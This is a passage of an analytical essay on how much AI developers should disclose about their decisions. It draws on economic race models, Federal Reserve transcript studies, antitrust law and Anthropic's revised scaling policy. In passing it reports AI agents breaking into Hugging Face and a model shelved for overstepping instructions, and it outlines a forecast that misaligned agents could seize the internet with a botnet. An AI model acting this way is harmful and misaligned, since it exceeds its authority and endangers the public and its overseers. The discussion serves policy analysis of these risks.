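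The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that publishing has a fixed cost. If the cost were instead a fixed share of the rationale's quality, a developer at the cut-off would keep more than *T*/2 by publishing whenever the share was under half, so everyone would publish, as in the free case. If the share were over half, nobody would. Exact thresholds such as 0.2 and 0.41 therefore help show how the argument works, but nobody should apply them to an actual company.

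A more serious problem is that developers may face no penalty for silence. An investor who distrusts a quiet company can offer less for its shares, but most people who use a chatbot don't know when its maker has declined to explain a delay, and wouldn't switch if they did. Unravelling requires an audience that notices which developers stay silent and treats them worse. Journalists, safety researchers and a few large customers currently come closest.

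Real companies also publish gloomy forecasts more often than these models predict, according to a 2020 study that Smith reports. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for delaying bad news. Developers have similar motives, and some have disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

Finally, rivals' reactions can make a company want to publish. Smith distinguishes news that helps one company from news that helps its whole industry. If a company reveals that it has cut its own production costs, rivals may produce less, and the company gains. If it reveals high demand for a product that everyone sells, rivals produce more. A developer's announcement that a new training method works could lead some rivals to give up and others to join in. In a race where the winner gains enormous power, rivals might also take less care.

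### How knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

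The teams also have a level of *enmity* towards one another. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add one point of risk in the half of cases where the team was already going to win. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

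If each team learns its own capability but not the other's, its best choice is to set its safety at half its capability, so the weaker team takes more risk. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the other team could overtake it by taking almost none. The leader can be completely safe only when it is ahead by at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42%.

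Armstrong and colleagues describe this result as an information hazard, since the teams would be better off not knowing. But the effect doesn't always run in the same direction. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, skill matters much less than willingness to take risks, and the race is more dangerous overall. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
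|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Developers already know much about their own models, so publishing moves them roughly from the second row to the third. This raises the danger in one race and lowers it in the other, where even the best team has low capability. In that race, teams that can't see each other's capability take large risks, whereas a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead has less need to.

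The model simplifies heavily by assuming that there is one winner, that every gain in safety slows development, and that no government or agreement can hold the teams back. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, a reader objected that AI systems have to be safe in some respects to work at all. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this objection, since few customers want a system that oversteps its instructions. But the objection doesn't apply to precautions that only delay a launch, such as months of extra testing for a rare danger.

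The model also holds enmity fixed, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust and sharing discoveries, and concede that secrecy can get in the way. If publication in the first race revealed every team's capability but also halved enmity from 1 to 0.5, the formulas would give a 23% chance of disaster, compared with 33% when each team knew only its own capability and enmity was still 1. A company that publishes only test scores shows its rivals how close the race is. If it also explains what would make it slow down, they may have less reason to fear its success. Nobody has measured whether explanations have this effect on rival executives, who may not believe them.

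Bostrom makes a similar argument about the value of a lead. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test the controls for an advanced AI after the rest of the system works. If a less careful competitor is close behind, the developer would lose its lead by taking those six months. Openness about algorithms and source code makes such close races more likely. Bostrom noted in 2017 that early openness might do no harm if the critical period was still far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway. That point is less reassuring in 2026, when developers are already pausing work on their most capable models.

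He thinks outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because a company can more easily fool itself about how safe its system is. Developers will notice if a model can't write working code, but a rare and dangerous flaw may go undetected for years. He therefore doesn't conclude that developers should say as little as possible. He has mixed views on openness about capabilities, which could help society prepare but could also make the race worse.

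OpenAI's pretraining figures from November 2026 are a real example of this trade-off. In the race model, publishing them is dangerous if rivals learn only how much they must hurry, but useful if it leads to the shared safety measures Pachocki hoped for. Rivals could already test OpenAI's public models, so the figures mattered most for what they revealed about models still in development.

### What competitors already know

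Bommasani and colleagues think developers can disclose much more before they face a serious trade-off. They want outsiders to know the motives and evidence behind a company's decisions, along with the decisions' costs and benefits. They argue that the industry is not yet at the *Pareto frontier*, where a company can't become more open without giving up some protection for its secrets.

On trade secrets, they argue that publishing what competitors already know does "minimal, if any," harm to a developer's competitive advantage, and that a developer can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. On security, they would let companies publish general descriptions of risks, especially when other models have shown the same problem. Companies should first report specific weaknesses to the people who can fix them. By this standard,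 the developer in the invented example could say immediately that testers had got past its safeguards, and describe the split files later.

It is hard to dispute that a company loses little by disclosing what its competitors already know. In Verrecchia's model, the cost of doing so is close to zero, so silence should look bad. But it is difficult to establish what competitors know. Two leading companies may have learned each other's methods from staff who changed jobs, while a smaller company is still guessing. An official statement can also confirm a rumour and make a rival willing to spend money acting on it. Still, rivals clearly know what a public model can do, what a company's published papers describe, and which launch dates have passed.

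The claim about the Pareto frontier is a judgement. Bommasani and colleagues say they "strongly believe" it, and they point to low disclosure scores, such as an average of 31% on how developers reduce risks. But companies might also disclose little because saying more would put them at a disadvantage. Better evidence would be a developer that published what its competitors withheld and lost nothing by it. The pretraining figures published by OpenAI and Microsoft offer a test. If neither company loses ground over the next year as a result, keeping those figures secret was probably worth less than developers had assumed.

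Bommasani and colleagues also expect public, verified safety measures to start a race to the top, because everyone would see which companies fell short. This need not contradict the race model, because the two arguments concern different information. In the race model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and nobody rewards them for being careful. Bommasani and colleagues are describing information about safety in a market where customers and governments can act on it, though it is uncertain whether they would. A developer can publish its safety measures and its reasons for them without telling rivals exactly how capable an unreleased model is. Where the reasons depend on the model's capability, the developer can say which threshold in its frontier safety policy the model has crossed. Rivals would learn something from that, but much less than from a full set of test scores.

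## Whether the debate goes better in public or in private

An executive who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may say so in a closed meeting but keep quiet if the company will publish what people say. The same executive may prepare a better argument for a public audience, and rivals who read it may decide to slow down too. Publicity could therefore harm a company's internal debate but still help the industry as a whole by making it easier for competitors to coordinate.

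### Impartial reasons and pandering

The political theorist Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, while the French assembly that began work in 1789 debated in front of crowded public galleries. Elster argued that speakers with an audience can't easily say that a proposal suits their own side, so they have to claim that it serves everyone. Many don't mean it, but to stay believable they must sometimes accept terms that hurt their own side, so debating in public improves their behavior a little.

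In private, a chief executive can justify a release to the board by saying it will raise the share price. In public, the executive has to explain why the release is safe enough for people who own no shares, and critics can quote that explanation when the company releases its next model.

Elster also saw the drawback that people are reluctant to abandon a position they have taken in public. James Madison, who attended the American convention, later said that the members would never have agreed on a constitution if they had debated openly, because they would have felt bound to defend whatever they said first.

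In "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), Simone Chambers separated two benefits that people expect from publicity: it makes speakers give reasons and answer objections, and it makes them appeal to interests the public shares. She thought a closed meeting could provide the first benefit if the participants disagreed enough to challenge each other, but that they might settle for reasons only insiders would accept. A mass audience pushes speakers to address the public interest, but it also tempts them to pander to what listeners already believe, which can make the debate less intelligent.

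If Chambers is right, it matters a great deal who takes part in a private discussion. When everyone at a developer's private meeting owns shares in the company and trained in the same few laboratories, they may speak frankly without raising the objection an outsider would raise first.

### Why advisers may hide their doubts

In "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005), the economist Andrea Prat distinguished between letting people see what an expert does and letting them see the results. He used a model to show that when people can see what experts do, experts who want to look competent may ignore what they know.

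Suppose, for example, that 70 of every 100 new models are safe to release. Half of all advisers are good and half are mediocre, and no adviser knows which kind they are. Good advisers always judge a model correctly, so they see a danger in 30 of the 100. Mediocre advisers are right 60% of the time, so they see a danger in 18 of the 30 dangerous models and 28 of the 70 safe ones, or 46 in total.

If advisers say what they think, an outsider should put the chance that an adviser is good at 39% (30 in 76) after hearing them recommend a delay, and 56% (70 in 124) after hearing them recommend release. Advisers who care about their reputation will therefore recommend release even when they see a danger. But 48 of the 76 recommendations to delay concern models that are dangerous, so an adviser who sees a danger is right 63% of the time and ought to speak up.

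The incentive reverses if outsiders later learn which models were dangerous. They will then estimate a 62.5% chance that an adviser who was right is good, and they will know that one who was wrong is mediocre, so an adviser who sees a danger does best to report it. But nobody sees the disaster that a delay prevented, so a developer's staff may never get credit for a correct warning.

Publicity can lead people to dissent as well as conform. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reviews models in which experts who know how good they are take unexpected positions to look clever. If a developer published its staff's arguments, some people might agree out of timidity and others might disagree to show off.

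In articles from 2004 and 2007, the political scientist David Stasavage argued that people who negotiate on behalf of a group take hard positions when the group is watching. They do this to prove their loyalty, even when they privately know that a compromise would be better. Talks break down more often, and the public learns little from the posturing, so it stays as divided as before. In private, negotiators can reveal what they know, but they can also betray the people they represent. A head of safety whose whole team will read the record might likewise reject a compromise that would have made the model safer.

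### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on these theories comes from an accident at the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the bank to be more open, most members learned that staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too.

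Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected their words to be published. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chair, had told Congress that members needed to test half-formed ideas on each other. He feared that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use this event as an experiment. They modelled committee members who care about their careers, then used a dataset of the committee's deliberations to test whether members voiced less dissent once they knew about the transcripts. They found that members became less likely to disagree with the chair. Voiced dissent is a better measure than votes, because the committee usually votes almost unanimously even when members disagreed in the discussion.

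Greenspan had feared this, but comparing before and after can't prove that the transcripts caused it. The economy also changed after 1993, and members may just have had less to disagree about. In February 1994, the bank also began announcing its rate changes immediately, which increased openness in another way at almost the same time.

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the transcripts from changes in the economy. They analysed all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, a total of about 5.5 million words. A computer program sorted the words into topics and estimated how much of each statement dealt with each one. The researchers then compared newer members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members had more of a reputation to build, so the prospect of publication should have affected them more.

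They also looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan usually said what he wanted to do about interest rates and the others responded, which left more room for improvisation and for pressure to agree.

After 1993, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. When discussing the economy, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics than their experienced colleagues, which suggests they prepared better. In the interest-rate discussion, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. So publicity seems to have led to both more preparation and more conformity.

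To find out which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how far members took up the topics a colleague had raised, using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages by their links. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the conformity. This is reasonable, since colleagues would have little reason to follow someone with nothing new to say. But influence over topics is an indirect measure, and it can't show that the committee set better interest rates.

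A shift of the real argument from the recorded meeting to private ones is unlikely to explain the findings. Greenspan used to visit the committee's Washington-based governors in their offices beforehand to explain which way he was leaning. The presidents of the regional banks had fewer chances for such conversations, yet the results were stronger when the researchers looked only at the presidents.

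### What carries over to an AI developer

These studies are about publishing deliberations, whereas a developer's rationale explains a decision it has already made. FOMC members had to worry that someone would quote their worst idea under their name. A rationale doesn't need to name anyone or include every idea the company rejected.

Central banks treat minutes and transcripts of their meetings separately. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published both, the Bank of England published only minutes, and the European Central Bank published neither. After its president, Mario Draghi, called for richer communication about "the rationale behind the decisions", the European Central Bank committed to publishing fuller accounts of its meetings, but not transcripts. The events of 1993 give an AI developer good reason not to publish recordings of its meetings, but little reason to withhold a page explaining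 its decisions.

Publishing the reasoning could still make people somewhat less candid in private discussions. If a company says which alternatives it rejected, colleagues and journalists may guess who proposed them, especially when only a few senior people took part. The company can reduce this risk by reporting the main disagreement without saying who was on which side.

Leaving out names probably also weakens the benefit. The newer FOMC members had a reason to prepare because outsiders would judge each of them personally, but nobody's reputation depends much on an unsigned corporate statement. A developer could recover some of the benefit by having the executive responsible for a decision sign the rationale. The executive would then have good reason to look for weak points beforehand, and junior staff could still speak freely.

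The conformity appeared in the part of the meeting where Greenspan set out his position and the others reacted. A developer might therefore ask senior staff to write down their views before the chief executive speaks. Nobody has tested this on the FOMC's data, but it would take little effort, and a company could do it however much it publishes.

Two other differences make the comparison less favourable to publicity. The committee kept close to a federal openness law that barred the full group from settling matters informally beforehand, while a developer's executives can move an awkward discussion to a phone call. The five-year delay also protected FOMC members from immediate embarrassment, whereas an AI developer's critics would want the reasons within days, while those critics can still affect the decision.

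### How rivals answered Amodei's essay

A developer's rivals also read what it publishes, and in 2026 the leading companies began to answer each other in public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed views on regulation in the space of five weeks. Later that month, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

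On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* also reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

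Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable agents, so nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. A critic can dispute this claim by arguing, for example, that companies would spend the time on something else.

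The botnet forecast is harder to assess. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face incident happened but objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he got from it to his prediction. The gap is serious because the forecast is the main reason to act within months instead of years.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would give outside reviewers, called embedded evaluators, nearly the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

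Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the full plan, though Altman had matched the one step that a company could take alone.

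The essay may not have caused Altman's pledge to admit evaluators. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But because Altman made the pledge in public, OpenAI's staff, its customers and journalists can check whether the company keeps it.

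On 22 November Pachocki went further and proposed limits that every developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models better. He wanted to base them on measurements including perplexity, the measure of text prediction whose values OpenAI published that day. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* sets out his reasons. Soon after OpenAI upgraded one of its models to a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki thought AI research might see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027, and that safety work probably wouldn't keep up. He linked to Amodei's essay in support of shared safeguards.

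Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he urged the industry to agree on common limits. But the proposal didn't include a numerical limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that Pachocki expected new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not propose that range as the limit. OpenAI had calculated its scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code, so other companies' scores aren't directly comparable. A company can also make a model more capable after pretraining without changing its score. Pachocki had therefore offered a basis for negotiation, and no other company had yet agreed to a limit.

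In a sequel published the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also gives an example of his "race to the top" in hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

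His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice whether or not it influenced them. Even so, the method can work only for practices that candidates know about, and they would not hear about a private promise between two chief executives.

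### Whether private talks could have done the same

Rivals can discuss some safety problems in private without much legal difficulty. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Lehane saw no need for one just to talk about safety. Several experts agreed with Lehane, citing an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

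An agreement to slow down is much riskier. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead explains that US law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks a lot like one.

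A company that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, has made no agreement and so runs little risk. Felstead thinks such a pause would achieve little because competitors would carry on. He also considers a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop. He finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

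Arguing that an agreement protects the public might not help companies in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing legal exemptions would only partly protect a pacing agreement.

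Making an agreement in public doesn't make it legal either. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis had used a call with investors to tell its only serious rival how it would set prices if the rival cooperated. Offering in a public essay to slow down if competitors do the same could raise a similar question, though the essay's safety argument is also meant for governments and the public. Amodei avoided the problem for his first step by committing Anthropic to it unconditionally. The problem is harder to avoid with Pachocki's common limits, because they are supposed to bind everyone.

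Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Public essays and private talks can't replace such a law, but if the proposal is public, legislators and those who would lose from the law can at least debate it.

The waiver got a hostile reception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators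 about a broad exemption, and that the Trump administration had dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

A private request might have had an easier start, but it would have excluded Gomez and others like him, whose objection is serious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. An agreed limit could protect both the public and Anthropic's lead. Private talks are good enough for exchanging technical warnings, but when rivals want to agree on how fast to compete, people outside the talks need to hear the reasons.

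### Evidence from a company with a policy agenda

Amodei's essay combined evidence about risk with a request for regulation. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had earlier warned in *Anthropic Against Itself* that this combination makes a company's evidence less believable. He argued that Anthropic was trying to be a neutral authority on AI's effects, campaign for particular laws, and keep its distance from the Trump administration, and that it could no longer do all three at once.

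Leicht was most concerned about warnings. A leading developer may be the first to know that an AI system has nearly caused a disaster, and people are inclined to believe its warning because companies don't normally exaggerate the dangers of their own products. If the company wants a law that depends on people being worried, they lose this reason to trust it. Opponents discount its reports, and the company may then feel it has to publish something even more alarming.

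A hypothetical example shows how large the discount can be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and expects any developer to report a real danger 90% of the time. If the reader believes a neutral company would raise a false alarm 10% of the time, a warning from that company should raise the reader's estimate to 69%. If the reader believes a campaigning company would raise a false alarm 60% of the time, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. The discount depends on what readers believe about the company, so even an honest company can face it.

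Leicht's worry was realistic. Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After the September essay, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* acknowledged that Amodei might have some benevolent intentions but judged his plan mainly by who would profit from it.

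But readers don't discount all of a company's evidence equally. Il Foglio was very hostile to the plan, yet it didn't dispute the Hugging Face incident, which METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face had each described. It rejected the botnet forecast, for which readers had only Amodei's word. Pachocki also tied his data to a policy proposal, but the data helped OpenAI's competitors, and METR staff quoted by thezvi welcomed its release. The METR staff already cared about AI risk, so their praise doesn't show that the data would convince a sceptic.

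Leicht recommended that Anthropic do less politics and concentrate on providing information. That might restore some trust over several years, though he admits that quick results are unlikely. But debates about legislation would lose a useful participant, although he doubts that Anthropic's support decides many of them. A company that kept its policy aims but stopped mentioning them would also be hiding part of its reasoning. It would do better to state those aims openly, publish results that weaken its case as well as those that support it, and let an outside group with no stake in the proposed law check the evidence first.

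## When different audiences are told different things: Anthropic's commitments and delays

Anyone can compare Amodei's two essays and ask why he changed his mind, but comparing what a company tells people in private is much harder. Suppose an executive tells an investor over dinner that the company will never release the most capable model on the market. The investor keeps their shares and repeats the remark to a friend, who takes a job at the company because of it. Two years later the company releases such a model. The remark was never written down or included in a contract, so the investor can't quote or enforce it.

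A private assurance like this can mislead people even if nobody lies. A company can tell a cautious funder one thing and an ambitious engineer another, and neither will notice. Even an honest company has no written statement to correct listeners with if they remember a firmer promise than the executive made.

The evidence about Anthropic's promises is uneven. It consists of documents, first-hand accounts of conversations, and hearsay about what other people heard or believed.

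### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. This is hearsay from a LessWrong commenter, who says they read Moskovitz's own statement before it disappeared from the web.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, says he discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, waiting for someone else to release a better model before catching up.

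Anthropic's first releases fitted this description. Claude 2 could take in longer texts than its rivals but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat its peers on most common benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. Whether Opus moved the frontier is therefore debatable, but Anthropic was no longer presenting its product as second-best.

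The commenter who had read Moskovitz's statement raised it with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some replied that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's strategy in practice a couple of years earlier. The group agreed that the episode was odd and changed the subject, which the commenter later regretted allowing.

These accounts disagree about what Anthropic is said to have promised. In Moskovitz's reported version, it would not advance the frontier. In Gwern's version, it could build the best model in the world as long as it kept the model private. The employees described a strategy, which a company can change without breaking a promise. Without a written commitment, nobody can say which version Claude 3 should be judged against.

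The commenter listed several possible explanations. The listeners may have read too much into Amodei's words, or he may have expressed himself badly. He may have made a real commitment and changed his mind. Less charitably, he may have chosen vague words to reassure an important backer, lied, or deceived himself. The commenter thought that even careless wording would be serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. All but the most innocent explanations, in the commenter's view, would be reasons to distrust his other reassurances.

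Two people separately reported similar impressions, which is better evidence than one account, but anyone who heard nothing similar had no reason to post about it. The public evidence suggests that Amodei left at least some listeners with a false expectation, but it doesn't show that he meant to.

The impression also spread to people who had not heard it firsthand. In 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release. Gwern says Altman used that praise as grounds for trying to remove her from the board.

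Employees told the commenter that staff asked Amodei hard questions in meetings and on the company's internal chat, and that he answered them convincingly. The commenter was not reassured, because an executive who is good at sounding reassuring would also convince staff. Outsiders can't judge the answers without access to them.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy said, and what people heard

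Some employees presented the RSP as a remedy for this vagueness. Another LessWrong commenter, who had been questioning staff about what the commenter saw as a broken promise on capabilities, says many of them denied that Anthropic had made such a promise but said the RSP was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter says employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to his ship so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

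The first version, from September 2023, partly supports this. Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of danger. It could also amend the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. Anthropic would publish any change before applying it.

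Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to the rules to be incremental. It could imagine loosening them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It promised that in that case it would consult governments and make its argument public as far as possible.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic went further and said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, reports that this version also replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 for that reason.

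A careful reader in 2025 would therefore have known that Anthropic's board could release the company from its commitments, and that it might do so in response to a reckless competitor. But the reader would have had little warning that Anthropic might remove the commitment to pause altogether. The commenter remembers employees describing a firmer commitment than the text did. By this account, they said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked, but never said that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones.

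Nobody has published messages or recordings that confirm these conversations, but there is some public evidence that staff took the policy this seriously. The employee who wrote down conditions for quitting included a severe or wilful violation of the RSP among them. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a defence of such policies titled "RSPs are pauses done right".

### Version 3.0 and the case for it

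On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the promise with regular Risk Reports, outside review in certain cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding.

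The Roadmap is more specific than the word "goals" suggests, but it is easier to satisfy than the old commitment. For example, Anthropic has a list of security improvements that would better protect its models from theft and tampering, and it aims to achieve "a strong majority of them", so it could miss several and still meet the goal.

Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, published a long explanation of the change under his own name. He thought the old policy had distorted incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold for helping to make weapons, it had to have certain safeguards in place, some of which it might not be able to build in time. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it, or to interpret the safeguard requirements loosely.

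He also pointed out that a developer may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. For example, tests might not settle whether a model would help a terrorist. Under the old policy, Anthropic might then have to stop because it couldn't show that the risk was low, yet it would have no evidence of high risk to persuade rivals or governments to stop too.

Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should slow down alone in that situation, because its rivals would carry on and the company would lose ground without making the world much safer. He wrote that things might be different if there were strong political support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it as much as safety required. Without that support, he feared "overreaching" could be harmful.

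Karnofsky's account does well on the five-point test because he gave the questions his view depends on, admitted drawbacks, and described a political change that might change his mind. But it is only one employee's account, and Anthropic can disown any part of it.

His point about incentives is persuasive, and the Risk Reports partly support it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the new policy, notes that he sees an advantage in Risk Reports not being able to block anything, because their writers can admit bad news without stopping a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the August 2026 report a model that it had no plans to release externally. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured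 improvements in its models.

Under the old policy, an admission like that might have forced a pause. Now it doesn't oblige anyone to act, so readers get a franker report but less protection. Anthropic also redacted an appendix in the first Risk Report it published under version 3.0.

Anthropic wrote another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. thezvi complains that Anthropic has one submission for the law and a different one "for real". The company has an understandable reason to promise less where the state can fine it for falling short. But someone who wants to know which promises Anthropic will keep under pressure should probably start with the compliance framework.

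### The critics' charges and Karnofsky's replies

Many commenters on Karnofsky's post thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One accepted that people had expected changes, but said they expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then commitments. This commenter had thought the pause was the whole point of the policy, and said people had chosen careers because of it.

Karnofsky replied that he had always regarded the first RSP as a "v1". He said that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that later policies would change only in their details. This is good evidence of what he expected, but he did not work at Anthropic when it wrote the first version. Readers had the text, in which Anthropic told them to expect mostly incremental changes.

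He had better support for his claim that his earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses. In 2024 he had suggested that a company might reserve the right to drop its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. One critic replied that this made his position consistent but did not excuse Anthropic, which could have stated directly in the policy that the commitment depended on other companies, if it always had. Version 2.0 came close to doing so, but only for a rival that had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to.

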